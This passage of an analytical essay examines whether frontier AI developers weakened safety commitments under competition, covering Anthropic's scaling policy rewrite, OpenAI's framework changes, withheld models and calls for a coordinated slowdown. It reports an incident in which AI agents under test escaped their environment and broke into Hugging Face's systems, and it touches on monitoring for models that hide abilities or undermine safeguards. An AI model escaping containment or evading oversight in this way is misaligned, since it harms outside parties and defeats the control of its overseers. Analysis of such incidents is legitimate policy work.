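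xAI launched Grok 4 without a safety report, which Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports*, contrasts with Musk's own warnings about AI. xAI later published the *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), its first model card according to *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the blog ailabwatch. Because xAI had never published a card before, a rival's launch isn't needed to explain the omission. The omission still mattered, because Microsoft found Grok 4 more likely to produce harmful content than the other models it had evaluated for its cloud service. xAI has since published more cards, including the *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated the day of that model's launch, and the *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026).

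Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that for Deep Think, Google at first cited its evaluations of the older Gemini 3 Pro and later said it had done additional safety tests. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro a week later with its own model card, it appeared that Deep Think had been running on the newer model all along.

OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 in April 2025, saying it was not a frontier model. Its more recent models have had cards at launch, but the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges that the cards lack required information. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that OpenAI had promised in May to assign each new model a risk tier in four categories, including loss of control. The cards for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra did not give those tiers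 and instead assessed the models under OpenAI's older Preparedness Framework. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied with California's law.

The longest delays in publishing safety reports date from 2025, when launches were less frequent than in 2026, and the later disputes are mostly about what the reports contain. If faster releases were steadily displacing the reports, the delays should have grown. Public criticism and California's law, which took effect in January 2026, may have made it riskier to publish nothing.

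### Launches that waited

Some companies have delayed a model while rivals released theirs. On 11 July 2025, Altman postponed the release of a model that anyone could download, saying OpenAI needed more time for safety tests. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI released a downloadable model, Kimi K2, the same day, but OpenAI waited until 5 August. OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to be careful, because it could not withdraw the model once people had downloaded it.

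In 2026 Anthropic at first gave its Mythos model to only a handful of companies. In June it launched Claude Fable 5, which it described as a model of the same class made safe for general use. Fable 5 passes queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 in April, with no visible effect on Anthropic's timing. Anthropic could sell Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in the meantime, which reduced the cost of waiting.

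Google was slow to respond to the launches of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. TechRadar's *'I also want to feel the frontier'* describes Gemini users' impatience for a new top model after those launches. Google released Gemini 4 Argon about 40 days after Astra. This delay is harder to interpret, because Google may have been taking care over safety or the model may not have been ready.

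## Have developers weakened their written safety promises?

A safety framework should make a company hold back a dangerous model whatever its rivals release. Anthropic published the first one in September 2023, and 11 other companies had followed by March 2026, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's commentary for the research group GovAI. Anthropic and OpenAI have since given up important promises and now let some of their precautions depend on what competitors do. Both have also taken on new duties.

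### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each requiring stricter safeguards than the last against misuse and model theft. Its central promise, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, was to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever Anthropic could not keep up with the required safety procedures. In version 2.2 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic still called the policy a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

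From the first version in 2023, Anthropic's promise allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being close to causing a global catastrophe that Anthropic's AI could help prevent. The second version, in October 2024, widened this exception considerably. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of Anthropic's danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to regulate.

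Version 3.0 took effect on 24 February 2026 and removed the general promise to pause.

| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Pause training or delay release | No general promise to pause |
| Careless rivals | Anthropic may lower its safeguards in response | Anthropic adopts the strongest safeguards only if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
| Theft of models by states | Protection required at a higher capability level | Protection recommended for the whole industry |
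| AI that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic must explain how it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | Threshold removed |
| Existing ASL-3 safeguards, mainly against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Overall risk reports every three to six months, covering some internal models |

Anthropic had eased smaller requirements before then. On its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that it once finished a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline, and that some of its tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. After missing the deadline, it extended the interval to six months, arguing that rushed tests were worse. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard, which no longer required it to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model.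 Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to need that standard. Anthropic said that the main danger came from large numbers of outsiders getting round the safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. That may be right, but the timing invites suspicion.

### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3.0. First, its danger thresholds had been much harder to apply than expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Second, the federal government had put competitiveness ahead of safety. Third, no company could provide the safeguards for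 the higher levels on its own. Anthropic cited a RAND report which found that the strictest security standard, meant to stop the most capable state hackers, was "currently not possible".

In version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem among competing developers. It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, those "with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping "wouldn't actually help anyone".

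Such a written admission is unusually direct evidence for the corner-cutting explanation. The reason it gives is also convenient, because it blames others. Anthropic would have had trouble measuring danger even without competitors.

Anthropic was not reacting to a particular rival either. It wrote that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted by thezvi, said staff had discussed this kind of policy since January 2025 and that drafts had circulated widely for at least three months.

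Another possible motive was that an old requirement was about to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet do an entry-level researcher's job, but said this was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out. Version 3.0 removed that threshold two weeks later. The change probably saved Anthropic little work immediately, because it had already published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 that covered some of the same issues.

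### What replaced the promise

Anthropic now publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists goals for security, safeguards, public policy and making its models behave as intended. It describes these goals as "not hard commitments" but promises to report openly on its progress. By April 2026 it had met two of them, by launching ambitious security research projects and completing an internal report on how keeping more user data could improve its safeguards.

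Anthropic's risk reports explain why the company thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. If a report relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models would be dangerous anyway, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's mission, must both approve it.

Outside review is required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge the report's conclusions. In April 2026 Anthropic also gave the trust the power to request a review and approve the reviewers.

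Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective from 8 July, revises a definition that affects when these duties apply. A model now counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress. The second condition would not be met if other obstacles kept progress steady, even if AI was doing much of the work. Anthropic also now sends fully unredacted reports to at least 200 employees, rather than to all staff with regular clearance, but it must disclose the existence of each redaction in the public version.

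An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations:

- **Anthropic is clearly ahead.** If it has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong case that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. This promise lapses once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- **All competitors with highly capable models have strong safeguards.** Anthropic will delay until its own are at least as good.
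- **A competitor has a better safeguard.** If Anthropic could adopt it at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

None of these promises covers a close race with a careless rival, which would be the most dangerous situation according to the corner-cutting explanation. In April 2026 Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances, but described this as a clarification. The first promise also resembles Armstrong and colleagues' model, in which the leader is careful in proportion to its lead.

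### A broken promise or an honest correction?

Critics argue that Anthropic benefited from a promise it was never going to keep. Oliver Habryka, whom thezvi quotes, recalled more than a dozen occasions when Anthropic employees told him that the policy constrained them. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh said that the company and its staff had used the promises to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to regulation. If he is right, the old policy may have helped delay common rules, and Anthropic now gives the lack of such rules as a reason for changing the policy.

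Thomas disputed the last charge, saying the aim was to show that such promises worked so that governments could write them into law. California, New York and the EU have since required developers to publish safety frameworks, which partly supports his account. But he conceded that the 2023 text and many employees' statements had made the commitments seem more ironclad than they were, and called this poor judgement.

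Few of the critics wanted Anthropic to follow the old policy to the letter. Habryka thought the policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but that the company should still be held to account for breaking a promise. If developers can drop a promise without losing trust, their rivals have no reason to rely on the next one, and the restraint that theorists hope for in an assurance game becomes harder to achieve.

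Williams and Freund at first disliked version 3.0 but came to see it more favourably. They argue that Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and use the exception, or drop the promise and explain why. Using the exception would have given it an incentive to understate how much danger its own models added. The old thresholds had a similar flaw, because a company that faces serious consequences for declaring a model dangerous has a reason not to do so. They also note that Anthropic has kept its existing safeguards, so the change removes only protection it had promised for later.

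They are less persuaded by Anthropic's response to the political climate. They argue that if only regulation can solve the problem, Anthropic should be campaigning harder for it. The company could also have promised minimum staffing or spending for its safety goals, since neither depends on what rivals do.

Nobody has settled empirically whether a pause by one developer would help. In Gan's scenario, the risk falls somewhat when one developer nearly stops. But all the developers in it put the same share of their computing power into safety, so it can't show what would happen if the most careful one dropped out. Anthropic's argument depends on the company being much more careful than whichever one would take its place, and remaining so under pressure.

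The new duties are more credible in one respect, because anyone can see whether a risk report arrives on time, whereas outsiders could rarely tell whether a model had crossed one of the old thresholds. Although the reports are a credible way to inform people, they are a weak way to stop a release, since a company can publish a frank report and release the model anyway. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger grows gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

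### OpenAI's rule about rivals

OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, allowed the release of a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which replaced it in April 2025, allows the release of a model with "High" capabilities if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Fortune (2025) contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier refusal to release anything above medium risk. The old rating already took safeguards into account, so the change is smaller than it sounds.

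A new clause lets OpenAI adjust its requirements for a type of danger if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has built or released a model with High or Critical capabilities in that area and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI says the last condition is meant to avoid a race to the bottom.

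OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior staff, also considers the "baseline risk" from other companies' models in its ordinary decisions about whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The three conditions don't apply to those decisions, so a competitor's dangerous model could make OpenAI's safeguards look sufficient without any formal adjustment.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion as a category of severe risk. According to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), OpenAI's recent models had already reached "medium" in that category. OpenAI said that persuasion did not meet its new criteria for severe harm, and that it could deal with misuse through its rules for users and its investigations of influence operations. It did not cite competition as a reason, and the old rules would have allowed it to release a model rated medium. But after the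 change, it no longer had to act if a later model scored higher.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, pointed out another omission that received less attention. The company no longer promised to test specially fine-tuned versions of its models, except for models it planned to let people download. Extra training of this kind can reveal abilities that ordinary tests miss.

More frequent releases also influenced the rules on testing. OpenAI wrote that it needed automated tests to keep up with faster launches, with slower expert studies to check those tests from time to time. It attributed the faster pace to technical advances and did not mention rivals. The framework therefore supports the idea that more frequent releases changed how OpenAI tests, but not that competition caused the faster pace.

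Some of the new text was stricter. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised stronger requirements for what counts as minimising a risk. It also began studying whether models could copy themselves, hide their abilities or undermine their safeguards. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praises the clearer structure and the attention to models misbehaving inside the company, but argues that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not specify how certain it had to be that its safeguards worked.

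### OpenAI's later revisions

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* brought back a risk close to persuasion by covering harmful manipulation, along with loss of control. OpenAI (2026) says the document shows how its practices meet legal requirements in California and the EU, while the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation. The EU's code of practice lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess. OpenAI thus accepted a type of work under a rule shared with other developers after reducing it when the choice was its own, as the corner-cutting explanation predicts.

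In its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI promised to halt development of any model with Critical capabilities until it had specified adequate safeguards. It also wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August 2026, it announced a rewrite because its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that the model had reached that level and described the stronger safeguards it needed. OpenAI assessed the model under the existing framework and released it two days after that confirmation.

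OpenAI did not update the framework in time, though it could argue that it kept its promise by specifying safeguards first. A rule that a company can satisfy by writing its own new standard does little to restrain it when it is in a hurry.

OpenAI's new rules, however, take substantial computing power to follow. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company now monitors the internal activity of its most capable models during reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. The system is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying behaviour, and it adds roughly 20% to the computing power required. It was not running on the model that broke into Hugging Face because OpenAI had underestimated that model.

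OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the tighter safeguards to that incident and to the evidence about Astra. A serious failure can therefore make a company more cautious even while its rivals release models every few weeks.

It is less clear who applies the rules. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

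### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

Google DeepMind made its precautions partly conditional a year before Anthropic's rewrite. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, it described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers did the same. This version, published nine months after the first, dropped the separate threshold for models that could acquire resources and act on their own, but added a section on models that might deceive the people overseeing them.

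In September 2025 Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation, five months after OpenAI had dropped persuasion from its own safety framework. Google DeepMind also extended its safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that could speed up AI research. The two companies faced much the same competition, so competition alone can't explain why they made opposite choices about manipulation.

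Meta's first framework, published in February 2025, covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta promised to stop developing a model if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe and the company could not reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely," the promise may not apply if a competitor has already released a model that gives the same help. In 2026 Meta published an updated Advanced AI Scaling Framework, and its tests of the Muse Spark model also covered loss of control.

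xAI published a draft in February 2025 that applied only to future models, then missed its own three-month deadline for a final version. The version it published in August set numerical limits. One allowed a model to be dishonest in up to half of the cases in a test called MASK, which checks whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. Grok 4 had been dishonest in about 43% of them. The framework was more specific than the draft, but a limit set above a model's existing score doesn't force the developer to improve anything.

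### Chinese developers

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more signed later. The 20 signatories included three Chinese developers, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and 01.AI. METR's December 2025 list has frameworks from 12 of the 20, but none from these three. Three other Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, never signed.

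In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments on testing for dangerous behaviour and setting up safety teams. In July 2025 the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" that developers should not cross. The framework resembles the American ones, but it does not bind the companies that build China's leading commercial models.

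These developers also have to comply with Chinese regulations, so their lack of company frameworks doesn't show that they are careless. It does make conditional promises harder to apply. Anthropic's duty to match its competitors applies only if there is strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has contained the risk of catastrophe. If a Chinese developer built such a model and published little about its safeguards, that duty might never apply.

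### Do companies keep the promises they make?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises they had made to the Biden administration, including testing models before release, securing them against theft and reporting their limitations. The researchers broke each promise into specific criteria and gave points for evidence published by the company. The average score was 53%, and the highest was OpenAI's, at 83%. The average for protecting models from theft was only 17%, with 11 companies scoring zero on that promise.

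A zero here means that a company disclosed nothing that met the criteria. It may still have protected its models, and companies have good reasons not to publish details of their security. The study is therefore better evidence that outsiders can't check the promises than that companies have broken them.

The companies' scores do not fit a simple version of the corner-cutting explanation. The seven that signed first, in July 2023, averaged about 69%, and they included the companies racing hardest: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The eight that signed that September averaged about 45%, and Apple, which signed in 2024, scored 13%. The leading developers also faced the most public attention and had the most time to comply, which could outweigh the effect of competition. Because the study compares companies at a single point in time, it can't show whether any of them was getting worse.

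In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling and colleagues (2025) scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%. Almost no company specified the capabilities at which it would pause development or set a numerical limit on the risk it would accept. A company that combined the best features of the existing frameworks would have scored 52%, so each could have improved its written policy considerably by adopting what others had already written.

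These scores predate version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy. Most developers had never made a clear promise to pause, so Anthropic moved closer to the rest of the industry when it removed its own.

### What clauses about rivals reveal

Four of the five American developers have written frameworks in which a competitor's conduct can affect their own precautions.

| Developer | Starting point | Effect of rivals |
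|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 to 2025 | Strong safeguards at each danger threshold | Could lower them if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protection |
| Anthropic, from February 2026 | Safeguards it expects to manage alone | Must raise them if all relevant rivals are careful, or if it is clearly ahead |
| OpenAI, from April 2025 | Safeguards that sufficiently minimise severe harm | May lower them after a confirmed breach, but must stay safer than the rival |
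| Google DeepMind, from February 2025 | Safeguards recommended for the whole industry | May adopt them only if others do |
| Meta, from February 2025 | No model that uniquely enables a catastrophe | A similar rival model can make Meta's less "unique" |

The companies have stated in advance, in their own policies, that a rival's carelessness could justify being less cautious themselves. This is some of the most direct evidence for the corner-cutting explanation, which predicts that developers will accept the burden of safety measures if their rivals share it but avoid bearing it alone.

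But the same clauses resemble the conditional cooperation that game theorists recommend. In the repeated version of the RAND game, a threat to speed up after a breach can keep both sides cautious. A developer that stayed careful whatever its rivals did would give them no such reason to hold back. However, the threat works only if the rival fears the added danger, so it will not deter a company that cares about little except winning.

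The two policies also differ in their starting point. Under OpenAI's clause, a developer begins with strong safeguards and lowers them only after confirming that someone else has not matched them. All companies could remain careful if they followed that rule. Anthropic's current policy introduces the strongest safeguards only after the company has evidence about others or a clear lead, so if every company in a close race did the same, each could wait for the rest to go first.

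The difficulty grows with the number of rivals, because a single secretive company would be enough to release Anthropic from its duty to match the others. If Anthropic had four relevant competitors, and each had an independent 80% chance of being able to prove that it was careful, the chance that all four could do so would be only 41%.

Williams and Freund feared that other companies would use version 3.0 as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding similar reports. OpenAI's costly monitoring and its call for safety documents before training are evidence against this. But both followed a serious accident, so they don't show that OpenAI would have resisted weakening its promises if the accident hadn't happened.

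## When have developers held back, and what does that show?

In 2026, Anthropic withheld its best model from the public for two months, and OpenAI stopped part of its training while competitors carried on. Neither decision fits a simple race to the bottom, in which no developer would give up an advantage that its rivals kept. Staff at several companies also asked for a way to slow down together. How far this evidence counts against the corner-cutting explanation depends on how much the companies gave up and whether they would accept rules requiring such restraint.

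### Anthropic withholds Mythos

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but said it would not make the model generally available. In tests, the model had found and exploited unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic gave access only to a small group of partners, mostly organisations that maintain important software, to use for defence. The software developer Simon Willison judged that the restriction sounded necessary (*Anthropic's Project Glasswing*, 2026).

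Anthropic noted in the model's system card that its Responsible Scaling Policy did not require the decision, and it judged that the catastrophic risks covered by the policy remained low. It was therefore more cautious than its policy required, which is hard to reconcile with a developer doing only the minimum.

The public waited 63 days for a model of the same class. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two versions of one new model: Fable 5 for everyone, and Mythos 5, with some safeguards lifted, for vetted users. Outsiders had spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak without finding one, though UK AISI had made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic accepted a less useful product in exchange for an earlier launch, writing that it wanted to release Fable 5 as soon as it safely could, even if that meant blocking harmless requests.

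Three days later, the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both versions. The suspension lasted several weeks, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The government imposed that delay, so it is not evidence of Anthropic's willingness to wait. By September the public could use an updated Fable 5.1, but its less restricted counterpart was still available only to vetted organisations, according to mythos.one's *How to Use Claude Mythos*.

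Anthropic gave up two months of general sales of its strongest model, during which OpenAI released GPT-5.5. But Anthropic kept selling other models and charged its partners two and a half times as much for Mythos Preview as it later charged for Fable 5. It may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Even in June, it planned to remove Fable 5 from standard subscriptions after two weeks unless it had enough capacity.

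The restriction also did little to slow Anthropic's own research, which shows that a developer can keep a model from its customers and still use it to build the next one faster. Employees had been using an early version since 24 February, the day the company's general promise to pause lapsed. Before giving them access, Anthropic spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage its internal systems, its first such review. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a March poll of 130 research staff. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI, though Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower.

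### OpenAI's pause after the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded by stopping its frontier models from running in research systems where they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold longer, until 28 August, and on 1 September OpenAI was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

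eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* points out that the pause was narrower than the word implies. OpenAI carried on with smaller-scale training and evaluation, and restored some research work fairly quickly under stricter controls. It wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no figures.

The release dates suggest that the pause set OpenAI back only modestly. GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, at most 64 days after GPT-5.6, while OpenAI's average gap between releases in 2026 was 53 days. Astra might have arrived sooner without the pause, but OpenAI's customers did not face an unusually long wait.

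OpenAI's decision to slow work on Astra is the clearest case in 2026 of a developer slowing its own research, at some disadvantage to itself, while its main rivals did not. Google released another Gemini model in August. On 14 August, after OpenAI announced the slowdown, Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasts the two companies' positions but notes that neither was stopping.

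OpenAI also had selfish reasons to pause. It could not safely run models that might break out of its own research systems. Andrew Freedman, who heads the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without a pause, and several senior safety staff had already gone. The corner-cutting explanation allows for such self-protection. The delay to Astra's release is better evidence against that explanation, because OpenAI was partly guarding against customers using the model for cyberattacks, and most of the victims would have been outsiders.

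Observers disagreed about how much the pause mattered. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, called it a positive sign and argued that developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) that keeping humans in charge will take more than a temporary pause by one company.

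### Calls for a way to slow down together

Anthropic had asked for a coordinated mechanism before the break-in. On 4 June, in *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to Anthropic's systems. They warned that this could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. They wanted the world to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier AI development", as quoted in To Vima.

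Anthropic asked for the ability to pause and did not offer to stop by itself, though Fortune (2026) described this as urging an industry-wide pause. Dawn quotes the company's argument that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" but accomplish much less than a joint one. A joint pause would need agreement from several well-resourced developers and rules on when it would start and end and who would oversee it. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* notes that the company gave few specifics.

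On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in, employees of rival companies published a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", which thezvi reproduces in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The signatories ask the American government to back international work on technology and institutions that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They say each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the acceleration of AI research.

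They did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they didn't want a pause now but wanted the option of one later, with support from a third party.

akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, recorded 1,134 signatories on the first day. The total passed 1,200 the next day and 1,300 by 4 August, when a congressman endorsed the petition in Gottheimer (2026), in *STATEMENT*. They included Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. According to an early count that thezvi quotes, about 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, with the size of each workforce taken from LinkedIn. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, was conspicuously missing. Its absence matters because one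 fast-moving developer outside an agreement could give the others a reason to leave it.

Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording and that he had discussed with White House officials the "need" to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He also said on a podcast that developers might have to slow down to give society time to prepare for new capabilities.

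Pachocki (2026) went further in September, arguing in *An Alien Mind* that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until developers have shared safety standards, and writes that OpenAI will act alone if necessary to hold back further scaling.

In the same essay, Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because he believes this is the only way to remain at the frontier. He also thinks the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI. He published the essay three days after Astra's launch, so his call for caution did not delay that model.

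### Keeping discoveries private without pausing research

A dispute over cryptography also showed the difference between controlling access and slowing research. In early December 2026, the New York Times reported that the National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes for the American government, had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. According to Digg's summary, the agency wanted a small team to do any further work in coordination with it. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, and they say these pose no immediate threat to the public.

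The 5 December *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said the companies had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but it did not announce a pause.

Developers who didn't pause weren't necessarily careless. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser argues for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. Yet a developer could use that argument to justify continuing almost any dangerous research, and Anthropic used a similar one in February when it dropped its general promise to pause.

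Developers limited who could use Mythos and who could see the cryptography findings, but they continued the work. The main exception is OpenAI's training pause, which followed an accident.

### Do developers need rules or proof?

Developers in a prisoner's dilemma would need binding rules, while those in an assurance game might need only proof that the others have slowed.

Statements from people who signed the petition support both accounts. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no developer was willing to stop unilaterally. His colleague Jason Wolfe wanted to start with more openness in the United States about training and internal use, then build the means to verify an international agreement. Experts told Nolan that developers want a neutral body that can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules. Such a body would solve either problem, so developers' desire for one doesn't show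 which problem they face.

Anthropic's refusal to join OpenAI's pause is weak evidence of a prisoner's dilemma. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, one firm's stop leads others to stop only if they learn of it quickly enough. Altman mentioned the pause in late July, but OpenAI did not publish its length and scope until 18 August. OpenAI was also repairing its own systems and never offered to stay paused if others joined. Anthropic said its safeguards already prevented the behaviour that had worried OpenAI.

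Restricted releases have spread. OpenAI gave only selected organisations early access to Astra, which Semafor compares with Anthropic's handling of Mythos. Developers may therefore match a rival's caution when they can see it. But officials had already made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers, so government pressure could also explain the similarity.

A developer in an assurance game should be eager to prove its own caution, since that proof could persuade others to slow down. So far, developers have done little to prove theirs and have shown more interest in checking on other companies than in opening themselves to checks. Anthropic's research institute plans to study what a verified slowdown would require and to bring rival companies together to discuss the risks. Apollo Research's complaint about its access to OpenAI is a sign of reluctance to be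 checked.

### Antitrust law as an obstacle

Competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to slow down. When companies agree to produce less, customers can end up with higher prices or worse products, so courts and regulators treat such deals with suspicion. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development.

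OpenAI and Anthropic's public disagreement over pausing in August is some evidence against a secret deal. But even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, had warned that the mere possibility of antitrust action might discourage it. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee who signed the petition, also listed antitrust as one of the difficulties in coordinating a slowdown.

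Companies can already cooperate in some ways. Felstead cites a 2025 exercise in which OpenAI and Anthropic evaluated each other's models, and an agreement to share information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. An agreed pause is harder to defend under antitrust law because it limits what the companies produce. This may explain why Amodei asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Altman is right that joint testing can go ahead without a waiver, but Amodei's concern does apply to agreements on how fast to develop AI.

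State legislators who sponsored frontier AI safety laws in New York, Illinois and California called for such an agreement in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026). They urged all frontier developers to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately, without waiting for the government. The companies would negotiate it together and let third parties verify it. The subscribers filed their lawsuit 15 days after the statement.

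An antitrust waiver could protect a genuine safety agreement, but companies might also use it to hold back products for profit. Most of the antitrust experts who answered the business group's question in the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. The two federal antitrust agencies had joint guidelines on collaboration between competitors until 2024, so new guidance would restore some of the clarity companies have lost.

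The legal risk also makes developers' appeals to Washington harder to interpret. A company that needed only proof that its rivals were holding back might normally approach them directly, but if it feared a lawsuit, it would ask the government to organise the talks. A company that needed binding rules would make the same request.

### Is the restraint sincere?

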